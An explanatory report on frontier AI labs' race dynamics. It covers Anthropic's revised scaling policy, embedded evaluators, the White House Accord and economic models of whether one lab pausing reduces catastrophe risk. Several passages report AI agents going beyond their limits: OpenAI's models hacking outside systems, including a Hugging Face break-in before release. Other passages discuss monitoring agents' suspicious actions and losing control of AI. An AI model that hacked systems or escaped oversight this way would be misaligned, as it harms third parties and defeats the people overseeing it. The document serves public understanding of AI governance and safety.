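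The revision does make it harder for Anthropic to use its rivals as an excuse without anyone noticing. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models pose similar risks, it has to discuss how its safeguards compare with theirs. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

Jared Kaplan told Time that it no longer made sense for Anthropic to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Competition therefore helped to loosen a safety commitment at the lab that had set the example. In its July text, Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so it gave up the promise to pause before a careless rival had tested it.

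According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original promises, defended the change, arguing that specific commitments had been a mistake and that public goals would work better. Commenters in the discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagreed about whether earlier writing on such commitments had meant that a company would pause alone. Anthropic's own account of its old policy suggests that it had meant this.

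OpenAI added its clause about careless rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy. The two labs may have responded to the same pressure, but similar policies can evidently also weaken together.

Anthropic has also shown restraint it had not promised. In November 2026 Amodei said the training delay Anthropic had disclosed in its prospectus would last at least six weeks, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). One critic quoted by Freedom Bunker suspected that the company had missed its schedule. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a delay is deliberate, which is one reason a voluntary one puts less pressure on rivals than a clear rule would.

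### How to tell whether a rival has followed

Labs face many of the same accidents, customers and governments, so they may adopt the same practice for independent reasons. Several kinds of evidence would suggest that one lab had changed another's conduct:

- The rival adopts a practice that it had not planned, soon after the first lab does.
- Its internal messages or its managers' testimony give the first lab's example as the reason, or mention recruits and customers lost to that lab.
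- The practice is costly, and the rival keeps to it when the cost rises.
- Companies that don't compete with the first lab for staff or customers adopt the practice later or not at all.

Embedded evaluators come closest to meeting these tests. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check Anthropic's training methods as well as its finished models and report incidents, much like bank supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman replied on X that this was a good idea and that OpenAI would do it too.

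Altman was responding to a specific proposal from a competitor, so this is better evidence of influence than the gradual spread of safety frameworks. But OpenAI also had reasons of its own. It had recently let METR and Redwood Research examine records of the Hugging Face break-in, and Altman said its staff had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. According to thezvi, both labs have since given evaluators less access than employees have, partly to protect their intellectual property.

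Still, Anthropic accepted the burden and exposure first, which made it easier for OpenAI to agree without losing ground to its closest rival. A campaigner outside the race could not have offered that.

### Asking governments for a common rule

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A copy of the signatory list made that day contains 1,134 entries (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). By the next day the total had passed 1,200, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior scientists at Meta and Google DeepMind.

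In an open letter quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, lab employees say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to pace AI development across the whole frontier. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but do not ask any lab to slow down immediately. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials. Few organisations outside the competition could expect that kind of access.

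In early September, the lead legislators behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to work together to "pace the frontier", in a document published by the New York State Assembly (2026). They had evidently picked up the phrase from the labs' employees, but the employees had asked the government for help, while the legislators wanted the labs to act.

In his September essay, Amodei went further than the employees' statement and said that the labs must slow the improvement of their models. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed an agreement among labs in democratic countries on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. He also wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

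Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of rival labs, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, all expressed support. But Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to reduce the risks of internal deployment.

Labs also kept releasing models. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the essay and that OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Sol minutes later. Amodei had asked for slower gains in capability. A lab can release a model it has already trained while slowing work on the next one, so these launches don't show that he was insincere, though they aren't evidence of a slowdown.

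The two most important governments rejected the idea. President Donald Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's leader, Xi Jinping, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump unveiled the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement signed by executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

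Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement names no common auditor or testing method. The table compares the agreement with what the labs' staff and Amodei had asked for.

| Request | What the Accord provides |
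|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators with access like an employee's | An outside auditor or evaluator, with few details of how the audits will work |
| Common safety standards | Regular meetings to develop them |
| Limits on the pace of AI progress | None |
| An international effort to develop tools for pacing | None, though the White House separately set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents |

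Amodei wrote in November that the Accord had advocated steps similar to embedded evaluation. The overlap is real, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, appears to have had much more to do with the text. A source quoted in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) said he began thinking about the pact at a state dinner for Xi the week before. According to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026), he discussed concerns about AI regulation at the dinner with the Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, then spoke to Nvidia's Jensen Huang and circulated a draft to other executives.

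NDTV's account doesn't mention Anthropic helping to draft the Accord. Freedom Bunker reports that after Amodei's September essay, Zuckerberg said labs should police themselves. The Accord largely lets them do so. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising the industry's self-regulation. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters that it was only "a start".

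The employees' statement and Amodei's essay may have helped to put safety on the agenda, or made regulation seem likely enough that Zuckerberg wanted a milder alternative. But the recent hacking incidents could have had the same effect on their own, so the public evidence shows that the requests came before the Accord, not that they caused it. The Accord's origins also show a weakness in the case for engagement, since competing at the frontier gives a lab access to the president whether it wants strict rules or weak ones.

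In his November essay, Amodei asked Congress for binding rules. Companies would have to assess risks before training powerful models or using them internally. They would also have to accept embedded evaluators and independent tests, and the government could block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor, and they would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. The same rules would apply to competing labs, at least within the United States.

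It is too early to know whether Congress will act. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably win the 60 Senate votes it needs to avoid being blocked. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 House members, but Democrats won only 56 Senate seats and roughly 250 House seats in November. If a bill passes, lawmakers' records might show whether Anthropic's advice changed it.

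### Ten people on the inside

Engagement might also work through employees at companies whose leaders care little about safety. In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research considers a company that is rushing to build powerful AI and takes few precautions against losing control of it. About ten of its staff are seriously worried. They can't persuade the company to accept a long delay, but they may be able to introduce measures that require little money or time, such as software that flags an AI agent's suspicious actions for a person to check. Researchers outside the company can help by making such measures less expensive and easier to install.

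The evidence from OpenAI is discouraging. Its executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems, according to a New York Times report relayed by Basu. The company added much stronger monitoring only after the Hugging Face break-in. But cheap precautions rarely make the news when they work, so the public record probably understates what insiders achieve.

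Critics of working at a frontier lab argue that such labs mainly speed up AI progress, whatever their safety staff intend, because much safety work also makes the models easier to sell. They add that new employees may never learn about the most dangerous projects, and that whistleblowers may be able to speak out only once before they lose their access.

Defenders reply that the labs need people who can apply outside research, and that even a tiny improvement in the chance of building superintelligence safely would be worth a career. But tiny harms matter just as much. An employee who raises one lab's chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point, but also speeds up the race, makes things worse overall if the lost time lowers the chances of researchers elsewhere by enough.

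Nobody can measure effects that small, so the disagreement depends mostly on whether a person thinks the labs' current approach to alignment could work. Someone who gives it a fair chance will want good people helping, while those who think it is bound to fail will expect that help mainly to speed up the race. The job also matters, since an engineer who monitors AI agents is less likely to speed up the race than one who trains the next model.

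### Should insiders call for a ban?

Some lab employees want an international ban on building AGI but don't say so publicly. In an essay on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Bagiński and Buteau argue that they should. They want these employees to explain that a saner world would agree not to build AI this dangerous until people knew how to do it safely. The employees wouldn't have to quit or call the present race insane. Bagiński and Buteau also want those with influence to press their lab to let staff speak without retaliation, and to disclose publicly if the lab refuses.

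Bagiński and Buteau think silence keeps people from learning how many others share their view. They also worry that working at a lab changes people's values, and that silent insiders give cover to those who join for money or status. They want the safety community to praise people who join and speak out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who join and say nothing.

The July statement offers some evidence that insiders soften their message. Nolan describes its language as careful and slightly vague, and the statement called for tools that could slow development but not for their use. Some signatories were much blunter on their own. Axios reports that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Nearly a quarter of the first day's signatories did not give their names.

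The wording may also reflect real disagreement, since people who want different policies can sign a mild statement together. Amodei, for example, says stopping or pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. thezvi wants him to say whether he would still oppose an indefinite pause if every relevant country took part. Without a clear answer, it is hard to tell how much of his opposition comes from fear of being overtaken.

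Insiders who speak out could lose the influence that Shlegeris hopes they will use. Managers may be less willing to accept even a cheap precaution from someone who publicly wants to ban their product. Employees may also fear for their jobs, particularly after three former OpenAI staff said the company had fired them for speaking about safety. Anthropic has promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage staff from raising safety concerns publicly. Its policy also prohibits retaliation against people who report violations, but that protection doesn't cover employees who campaign for a ban.

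Employees can also gain influence by leaving. Alberto credits Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with bringing safety concerns into the mainstream shortly before Amodei published his September essay. The warning probably carried more weight because Coxon had worked at a frontier lab.

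## What do models of the AI race say about one lab stepping back?

Whether a lab should stay in the race depends partly on what its rivals would do if it left. Researchers can't test this by experiment, so they have built mathematical models of the race. They give each lab a goal, such as winning a commercial prize without causing a catastrophe, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no lab could do better by changing only its own choice.

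### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its skill minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution is the chance that its AI is safe, so if it chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster.

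A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster if it wins. Its choice depends partly on how much it minds losing, called enmity (*e*) in the model. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who builds a safe AI, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The choice also depends on how widely skill varies between teams, which can range from 0 to μ. When μ is large, the more skilled team usually wins, so cutting precautions gains little.

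If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a precaution level of μ/(*en*), capped at 1. Adding teams therefore makes all of them less careful. The table applies the paper's formulas to a race with full enmity and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
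| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

This race is more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities, because they can then tell when skimping on safety would help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader does so to stay ahead when it sees a rival close behind.

Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then cut corners, and the best of five teams is seldom weak. At μ = 10, the risk falls from 1.3 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five.

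In most cases in Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is safer with fewer labs, so a lab that leaves reduces the danger. They recommend encouraging teams to merge. But the teams in the model all choose how careful to be once, at the same time, so none can respond to a rival slowing down. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome, so a very careful lab that loses does not make the race safer, and its precautions make it more likely to lose.

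### What a month of delay is worth to a racing lab

Gan's model of competing labs also includes the passage of time. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. AI systems in use add some danger every month, and training a stronger system adds more. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers. A delay therefore helps if the extra knowledge reduces danger by more than the extra months of using dangerous systems increase it.

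Each lab decides what share of its compute to spend on capability research. More research brings its reward sooner and improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but also adds to a danger that threatens every lab. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Gan's main example |
|---|---|---|
| V | How much one more month of delay reduces the total danger | Depends on how fast the labs are going |
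| N | The number of labs | 3 |
| r | The cost of waiting a month for any reward | 0.25% |
| κ (kappa) | How strongly a head start improves a lab's odds of winning the prize | 0.075 a month, so a year's head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 2.5 |
| π (pi) | The prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain | 0.5 |

The total danger, H, is the sum of the monthly risks. The probability of catastrophe is a different number, 1 − e^(−H), so a total danger of 1.39 means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe.

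With these values, Nr is 3 × 0.25 per cent, or 0.75 per cent. The term for the prize is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 per cent. A racing lab will therefore wait another month only if that reduces the total danger by about 8.3 percentage points.

The figure is high because the lab counts only the third of the danger that it causes, while it keeps all of the benefit of arriving earlier. If a common rule slows all three labs together, nobody's chance of winning changes and the group counts all of the danger, so the condition simplifies to V ≥ r. A month's delay is then worth accepting if it reduces the danger by as little as 0.25 points, about one thirty-third of the reduction needed when one lab slows alone.

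Research speeds up until a month of delay becomes valuable enough to meet the condition. The table shows where that leaves the labs.

| Scenario | Share of compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One of the three nearly stops | 0.06% at that lab, 35% at its rivals | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
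| Four labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| A common rule binds three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

### A lab that slows

When one of the model's three labs cuts its capability research almost to nothing, the chance of catastrophe falls by 18 percentage points. This is a worthwhile reduction, but only 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three labs. A milder cut, from a research share of 50 per cent to 10 per cent, has less effect. The lab's rivals reduce their shares only to 46 per cent, and the risk falls to 68 per cent.

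Most of the 18 points come from the lab's own restraint. If the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the risk under Gan's formulas would still be about 61 per cent, so their slowdown accounts for only about four points.

This calculation assumes that each lab adds its own danger, however many others are doing the same work. That is reasonable if the worry is that any lab might lose control of a model, since two labs have fewer chances to lose control than three. It is much less reasonable if the danger depends on the most advanced model in the world. When one of three equally advanced labs stops, the other two still build more advanced models, so the benefit could be close to zero.

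If an enclave had no interest in the prize, the prize term would drop out of the condition. The enclave's threshold would fall from 8.3 to 0.75 per cent, and it would put only 0.33 per cent of its compute into capability research. A non-profit might come close to this, but Safe Superintelligence probably would not, because its investors are paying for a chance at the prize even though it sells nothing today.

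### A lab that leaves, and a new one

The two-lab race has a catastrophe risk of 53 per cent, slightly below the 57 per cent when one lab nearly stops. These two situations are almost the same, and the gap comes from how Gan counts danger. In the main version, the total danger at any given speed is the same however many labs there are, so each of two labs accounts for half. Because each is responsible for a larger share, each slows much further, to 11 per cent. If each lab instead always accounts for the same amount of danger, Gan's formulas give a risk of roughly 56 per cent for two labs. So leaving permanently isn't clearly better than nearly stopping.

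In Gan's model, adding a fourth lab raises the risk from 75 to 81 per cent. All four labs then spend 95 per cent of their compute on capability research and 5 per cent on safety, leaving none for customers. Real labs could not race this hard for long, because customers pay for their chips. The fourth lab also starts level with the others and has as much compute, which no real start-up would. Gan's figure is therefore a poor guide to how much Anthropic's founding in 2021 mattered, and an even poorer guide to the effect of a company of 50 people.

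*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches the same conclusion about the number of firms from different assumptions. In its model, each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, a larger part of the total goes to speed, and AGI becomes more dangerous. A common objection to leaving is that rivals would take over the departing lab's chips and staff. In this model, the race would still be safer, because the same resources would be divided among fewer firms.

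Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off. A catastrophe would harm each firm whether or not it took part, so each may as well try to win. Asked why such firms would continue, Dziuda answered, "Because other firms are racing" (University of Chicago, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*). A safety-minded founder who joins for that reason may be acting sensibly, given what other firms are doing, and still make the race worse.

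### When rivals speed up instead

In Gan's model, rivals don't always slow down when one lab holds back. The restrained lab's chance of winning falls, so every rival's chance rises. A rival whose chance is still below a half then has a reason to hurry, because an extra month's head start improves its chance by more than before. But the rival also expects more from the future, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and less need of a further advantage.

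Which effect is larger depends on the size of the prize relative to what each lab keeps even if it loses. If N equal labs are competing, a small act of restraint by one makes its rivals slow down if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times that amount, and speed up if it is less. The threshold is zero with two labs, so the rival always slows down, and it rises to 3 with three labs and 8 with four. Gan's main example has three labs and a prize of exactly three times what a lab keeps if it loses, so the rivals don't respond to a small cut, but they do respond to a large one.

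Restraint is therefore more likely to backfire in a crowded industry, or in one where losing does a company little harm. A lab can't easily tell whether it is in such an industry, because nobody has measured how much winning is worth. Companies that can come third and still have thriving businesses may care less about winning than their leaders say.

Bueno de Mesquita's team is more optimistic. They find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. Making that commitment convincing is difficult for companies that have changed their safety policies under pressure. In Gan's model, a joint pledge to go slowly would not last without enforcement, because each lab would gain by speeding up again.

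Rivals may also have their own reasons to wait. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, study when firms release a risky product. A first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, especially when they use similar technology. But firms may also hold back to learn from a rival's experience. If they do, and the lab they were waiting for steps back, another firm has to release first before the rest can learn from it.

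### Full publication as a remedy

One of Gan's results goes against the usual advice to keep capability findings secret. If every lab had to publish all its capability research immediately, research would no longer improve any lab's chance of winning the prize, because no lab could get ahead of the others. More research by one lab would bring forward every lab's models and increase the danger, so each lab would weigh the danger against the earlier date as the group would. Labs would accept a month's delay when V ≥ r, the same condition as under a common rule, and research would fall to the same 0.06 per cent of compute.

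The result depends on every lab publishing all its research immediately. If labs publish after a delay, each keeps a head start for the length of the delay. If they can withhold some research, they have a reason to keep their best ideas private. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published work, and criminals, who might use it.

The result also doesn't show that one lab should publish everything if its rivals don't. They would get its discoveries while keeping their own secret, so they might go faster. MIRI and Conjecture faced that situation when they chose secrecy, and Gan's argument doesn't show that they were wrong.

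### Audits without a speed limit

Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord. The Accord provides for audits but doesn't limit speed, so each lab in the model gains as much from hurrying as before, and the three labs still put half their compute into capability research.

Audits could reduce the risk by making labs do more safety work. If every lab had to raise the share of its compute devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 54 per cent. But the labs would also raise their capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, because better safety would make them less afraid of moving fast. A common rule combined with the same safety work would reduce the risk to about 4 per cent.

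If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would again race faster, which would cancel roughly a quarter to a third of the gain. The Accord could still do a lot of good by this estimate. A cut from 75 to 54 per cent is slightly larger than the one a lone lab achieves by almost stopping, and it leaves every lab in business. But the Accord does not require a 25 per cent share, or any other.

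### When a leader chooses to pause

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps to it. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold, the level of capability that people know how to handle safely, rises at a steady speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and the danger stays the same or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold.

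A firm's profits rise at rate α as its own capability grows, and fall at rate β as its rival's capability grows. Fudenberg and Koh compare "racing", in which both firms always go at full speed, with "pacing", in which firms that are level at the threshold advance only as fast as the threshold does. The third column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the values from one of their examples.

| Danger from racing | Condition | In the example | Which pattern is an equilibrium? |
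|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Racing only |
| Medium | Between the two limits | From 0.5 to 1 | Either |
| High | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing only |

The danger in this table is an average rate of disaster for firms that start at the threshold and race from there. A firm does better by racing when this rate is low, whatever its rival does, but when the rate is high, even a firm whose rival never slows down gains from a short period at a safe speed.

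In the middle range, what a firm does depends on what it expects from its rival. Suppose one firm has a small lead and has just reached the safety threshold. If it slows to the pace of safety progress, and its rival catches up and then keeps to that pace too, the leader loses its advantage but protects its future profits. If it expects the rival to race on after catching up, it would be giving up its lead for only a short period of safety. In the example, slowing down is then worth 0.340 and racing immediately is worth 0.345, so the leader races.

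The difference is only about 1.5 per cent, and the danger is the same in both cases. To pause, a leading lab in this position needs a good reason to think that its rival will stop racing once the two are level. It doesn't need to become more altruistic.

If capabilities are already far beyond what is safe, safety research would take so long to catch up that the leader may race forever rather than wait. The firms' starting position matters a good deal because OpenAI's chief scientist and many lab employees have said that safety methods are behind.

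Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that keeps to the threshold gives up less growth. A separate safety body could therefore help in this model without training frontier models itself. But safety research alone might not be enough. When the danger rises in proportion to the gap, both firms still race in some cases, even if safety progress is almost as fast as full-speed development.

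### A stop that nobody can reverse

A lab that sells its chips and dismisses its engineers can't easily resume. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), covers this case. In the model, two firms advance at the same speed until one stops for good, and the danger ends when both have stopped. At first, the profits from a better model outweigh the added danger. After a certain point, each firm would rather stop, provided the other does too.

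If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond that point. A firm that stops there knows its rival will follow. If a firm stops earlier, its rival carries on alone for a while, but still goes no further than that point.

The outcome can be much worse when firms are slow to learn that a rival has stopped. The firm that stops first loses ground until its rival notices, and the danger continues in the meantime. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

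Whether the firms stop also depends on how much they trust each other. In a version of the model where both firms would already prefer a joint stop, each may suspect that the other is the kind of firm that never stops. With little trust, they always race to disaster. With moderate trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two firms willing to stop are very unlikely to race forever.

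Somewhat quicker detection of a rival's exit can remove an equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. A firm that can quickly confirm its rival's exit has more reason to wait for it, and if both wait, neither stops. Only very quick detection restores that equilibrium.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker result that a larger catastrophe does nothing to deter players from launching. The risk of catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out when they decide when to launch. A lab that thinks somebody will launch an equally dangerous system anyway has little reason to wait, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms can pause because their restraint changes how much danger they face. The mathematics doesn't settle whether somebody else would build it anyway, because each model assumes an answer.

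### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

A lab that keeps its best models for internal use also hides how fast it is progressing. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* includes a version in which rivals see a model only when its developer deploys it, after a fixed delay. Even if two firms have agreed to keep pace with safety research, one can go at full speed throughout the delay before the other finds out. By then, its rival can't catch up by racing in response.

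The cheating firm's lead equals the delay multiplied by (1 − g). With g at 0.5 and a six-month delay, its lead is what it could develop in three months at full speed. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore works only if the delay is short enough. When danger is high, pacing can work at any delay, and when danger is low, it can't work at all. Both firms racing remains a possible outcome at every delay.

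Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the labs could shorten the delay. This is a stronger argument for the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised than the usual argument that they catch mistakes, because it gives each lab a selfish reason to want evaluators at its rival. For this to work, the evaluators would have to tell the rival, or the public, how fast a lab was advancing. Anthropic removed much of METR's evidence on that subject, so METR could not publish it.

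The model probably understates the harm from secrecy, because the hidden AI systems in it earn no money and pose no danger until their release. But OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face before their release, and Anthropic's unreleased Model 2 was already helping with the company's work.

Armstrong's team found that knowledge makes a race more dangerous, which seems to contradict this. But the teams in their model make a single choice after learning how skilled their rivals are, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms can see a rival break an arrangement and respond. Information about who is ahead is more useful for racing than for restraint unless there is an arrangement to protect.

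### How long a leader could wait

A lone pause looks far more effective in another of Gan's papers, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models two countries, with the leader six months ahead. At first the follower gets 81 per cent of its progress from the leader's discoveries. When the leader stops, the follower has fewer and fewer discoveries left to use, so it needs 12 months to draw level rather than six.

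If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 per cent. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, the chance falls to 29 per cent, almost as low as the 27 per cent when both pause. The lone labs in Gan's other model achieved much less, partly because they had no lead to use up. The leading country also resumes after gaining a year of safety knowledge, early enough to finish first.

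The result assumes that the first country to finish ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI to defend against the other's. If it doesn't, the follower's unsafe development continues. For a 24-month pause by both countries, Gan reports a 7 per cent chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger and a 79 per cent chance if it doesn't.

A leading lab would also have less time than a leading country. The follower in the main example does little research of its own. A follower that was also six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. The top American labs are closer to this second case, and are often less than six months apart. A leader using this strategy would therefore have to pause briefly at the most dangerous moment rather than leave the race permanently.

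### What carries over to real labs

These percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. Gan took the 75 per cent risk and the 18-month takeoff from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed the 50 per cent research share, without market evidence, and chose the value of κ that would make racing labs behave that way. Three racing labs would face a 49 per cent risk if a head start mattered half as much, and an 81 per cent risk if it mattered twice as much. Uncertainty about how much a head start matters therefore changes the risk by more than the arrival or departure of a lab does.

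The comparison between racing and a common rule is more robust. When Gan starts from a 25 per cent risk instead of 75, a common rule still reduces it to about 4 per cent. In most of the models, more competitors also make a race more dangerous. A lab considering slowing down would most like to know whether its rivals would follow, but the models give different results on this.

In Gan's race model, labs can't choose how much safety work to do, so the model leaves out one of the best options a real lab has. In Gan's model of a single lab, moving compute from customers to safety can reduce the risk without slowing capability research. Firms in Bueno de Mesquita's model can choose between speed and safety, but only once.

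The labs in Gan's model are also equally careful, so the model can't be used to test the main argument for engagement, which is that a careless lab would take a careful lab's place. Each lab's supply of chips grows on a fixed schedule, whatever its rivals do. In reality, a lab that left would free chips, customers and researchers for its rivals, and its exit might make investors either eager to fill the gap or frightened of the industry.

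None of the models includes the effect of one lab's exit on governments. That effect matters because a common rule accounts for most of the possible benefit in Gan's figures, which allow a rough comparison between stopping and staying. A lone lab that almost stops achieves 27 per cent of what a common rule would. A lab that kept racing would do equally well if its influence made a common rule 27 percentage points more likely than it would be after the lab stopped. The required difference is smaller if the danger comes mainly from the world's most advanced model, because stopping alone then achieves less. If a dramatic exit would itself push governments towards a common rule, a lab that stayed would have to raise the chance of one by correspondingly more.

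## What would follow if a leading lab stopped by itself?

The dispute over stopping alone is mostly about politics, which the models leave out. A leading lab's exit might push governments towards a common rule, or it might remove one of that rule's strongest advocates.

### Anthropic's case against pausing alone

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June 2026, warns that AI may soon be able to design and train its own successors (recursive self-improvement). Marina Favaro and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark write that more time to prepare would probably be good, but that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. A single lab could pause immediately, but this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. It would change which developer leads without starting the wider public deliberation that Favaro and Clark think is missing.

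Anthropic expects that it would slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Such a pause would require several well-funded labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Anthropic considers a pause harder to police than limits on nuclear missiles, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, chips have many ordinary uses, and a lab that secretly carried on could take the lead.

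Critics reply that it may hardly matter who leads. If a capable AI can work out how to align superintelligence, any leading company will have it do so, because no company wants to lose control of its own system. If alignment is extremely hard, a careful leader will fail too. The first conclusion doesn't follow, since a company can want to keep control and still cut corners to stay ahead. But the reply does show that a careful leader matters most if alignment is neither very easy nor nearly impossible.

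Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, seems to hold such a view. According to Axios, Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Someone who believes this should want the lab to continue only if its care reduces the danger by more than its competition increases it.

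### How rival labs responded

Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control* reported that OpenAI, Google's parent company Alphabet, xAI, Meta and the French developer Mistral did not immediately respond to questions about joining a pause. Four days after Anthropic's essay, Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed", but did not offer to slow OpenAI. Their first goal was to build an automated AI researcher, partly because they think people will need such systems to make enough progress on alignment. If they are right, stopping too early would also delay the tools that might make AI safe.

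OpenAI has since moved closer to accepting restraint by individual labs. In September Pachocki argued that voluntary slowdowns should become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026). On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that the company would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier lab to make the same commitment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that the commitment has no threshold, timetable or means of enforcement.

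At Google DeepMind, support has come from individuals, including Demis Hassabis and the senior scientists who signed the July statement on pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed that statement as companies within hours of its publication, according to *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026).

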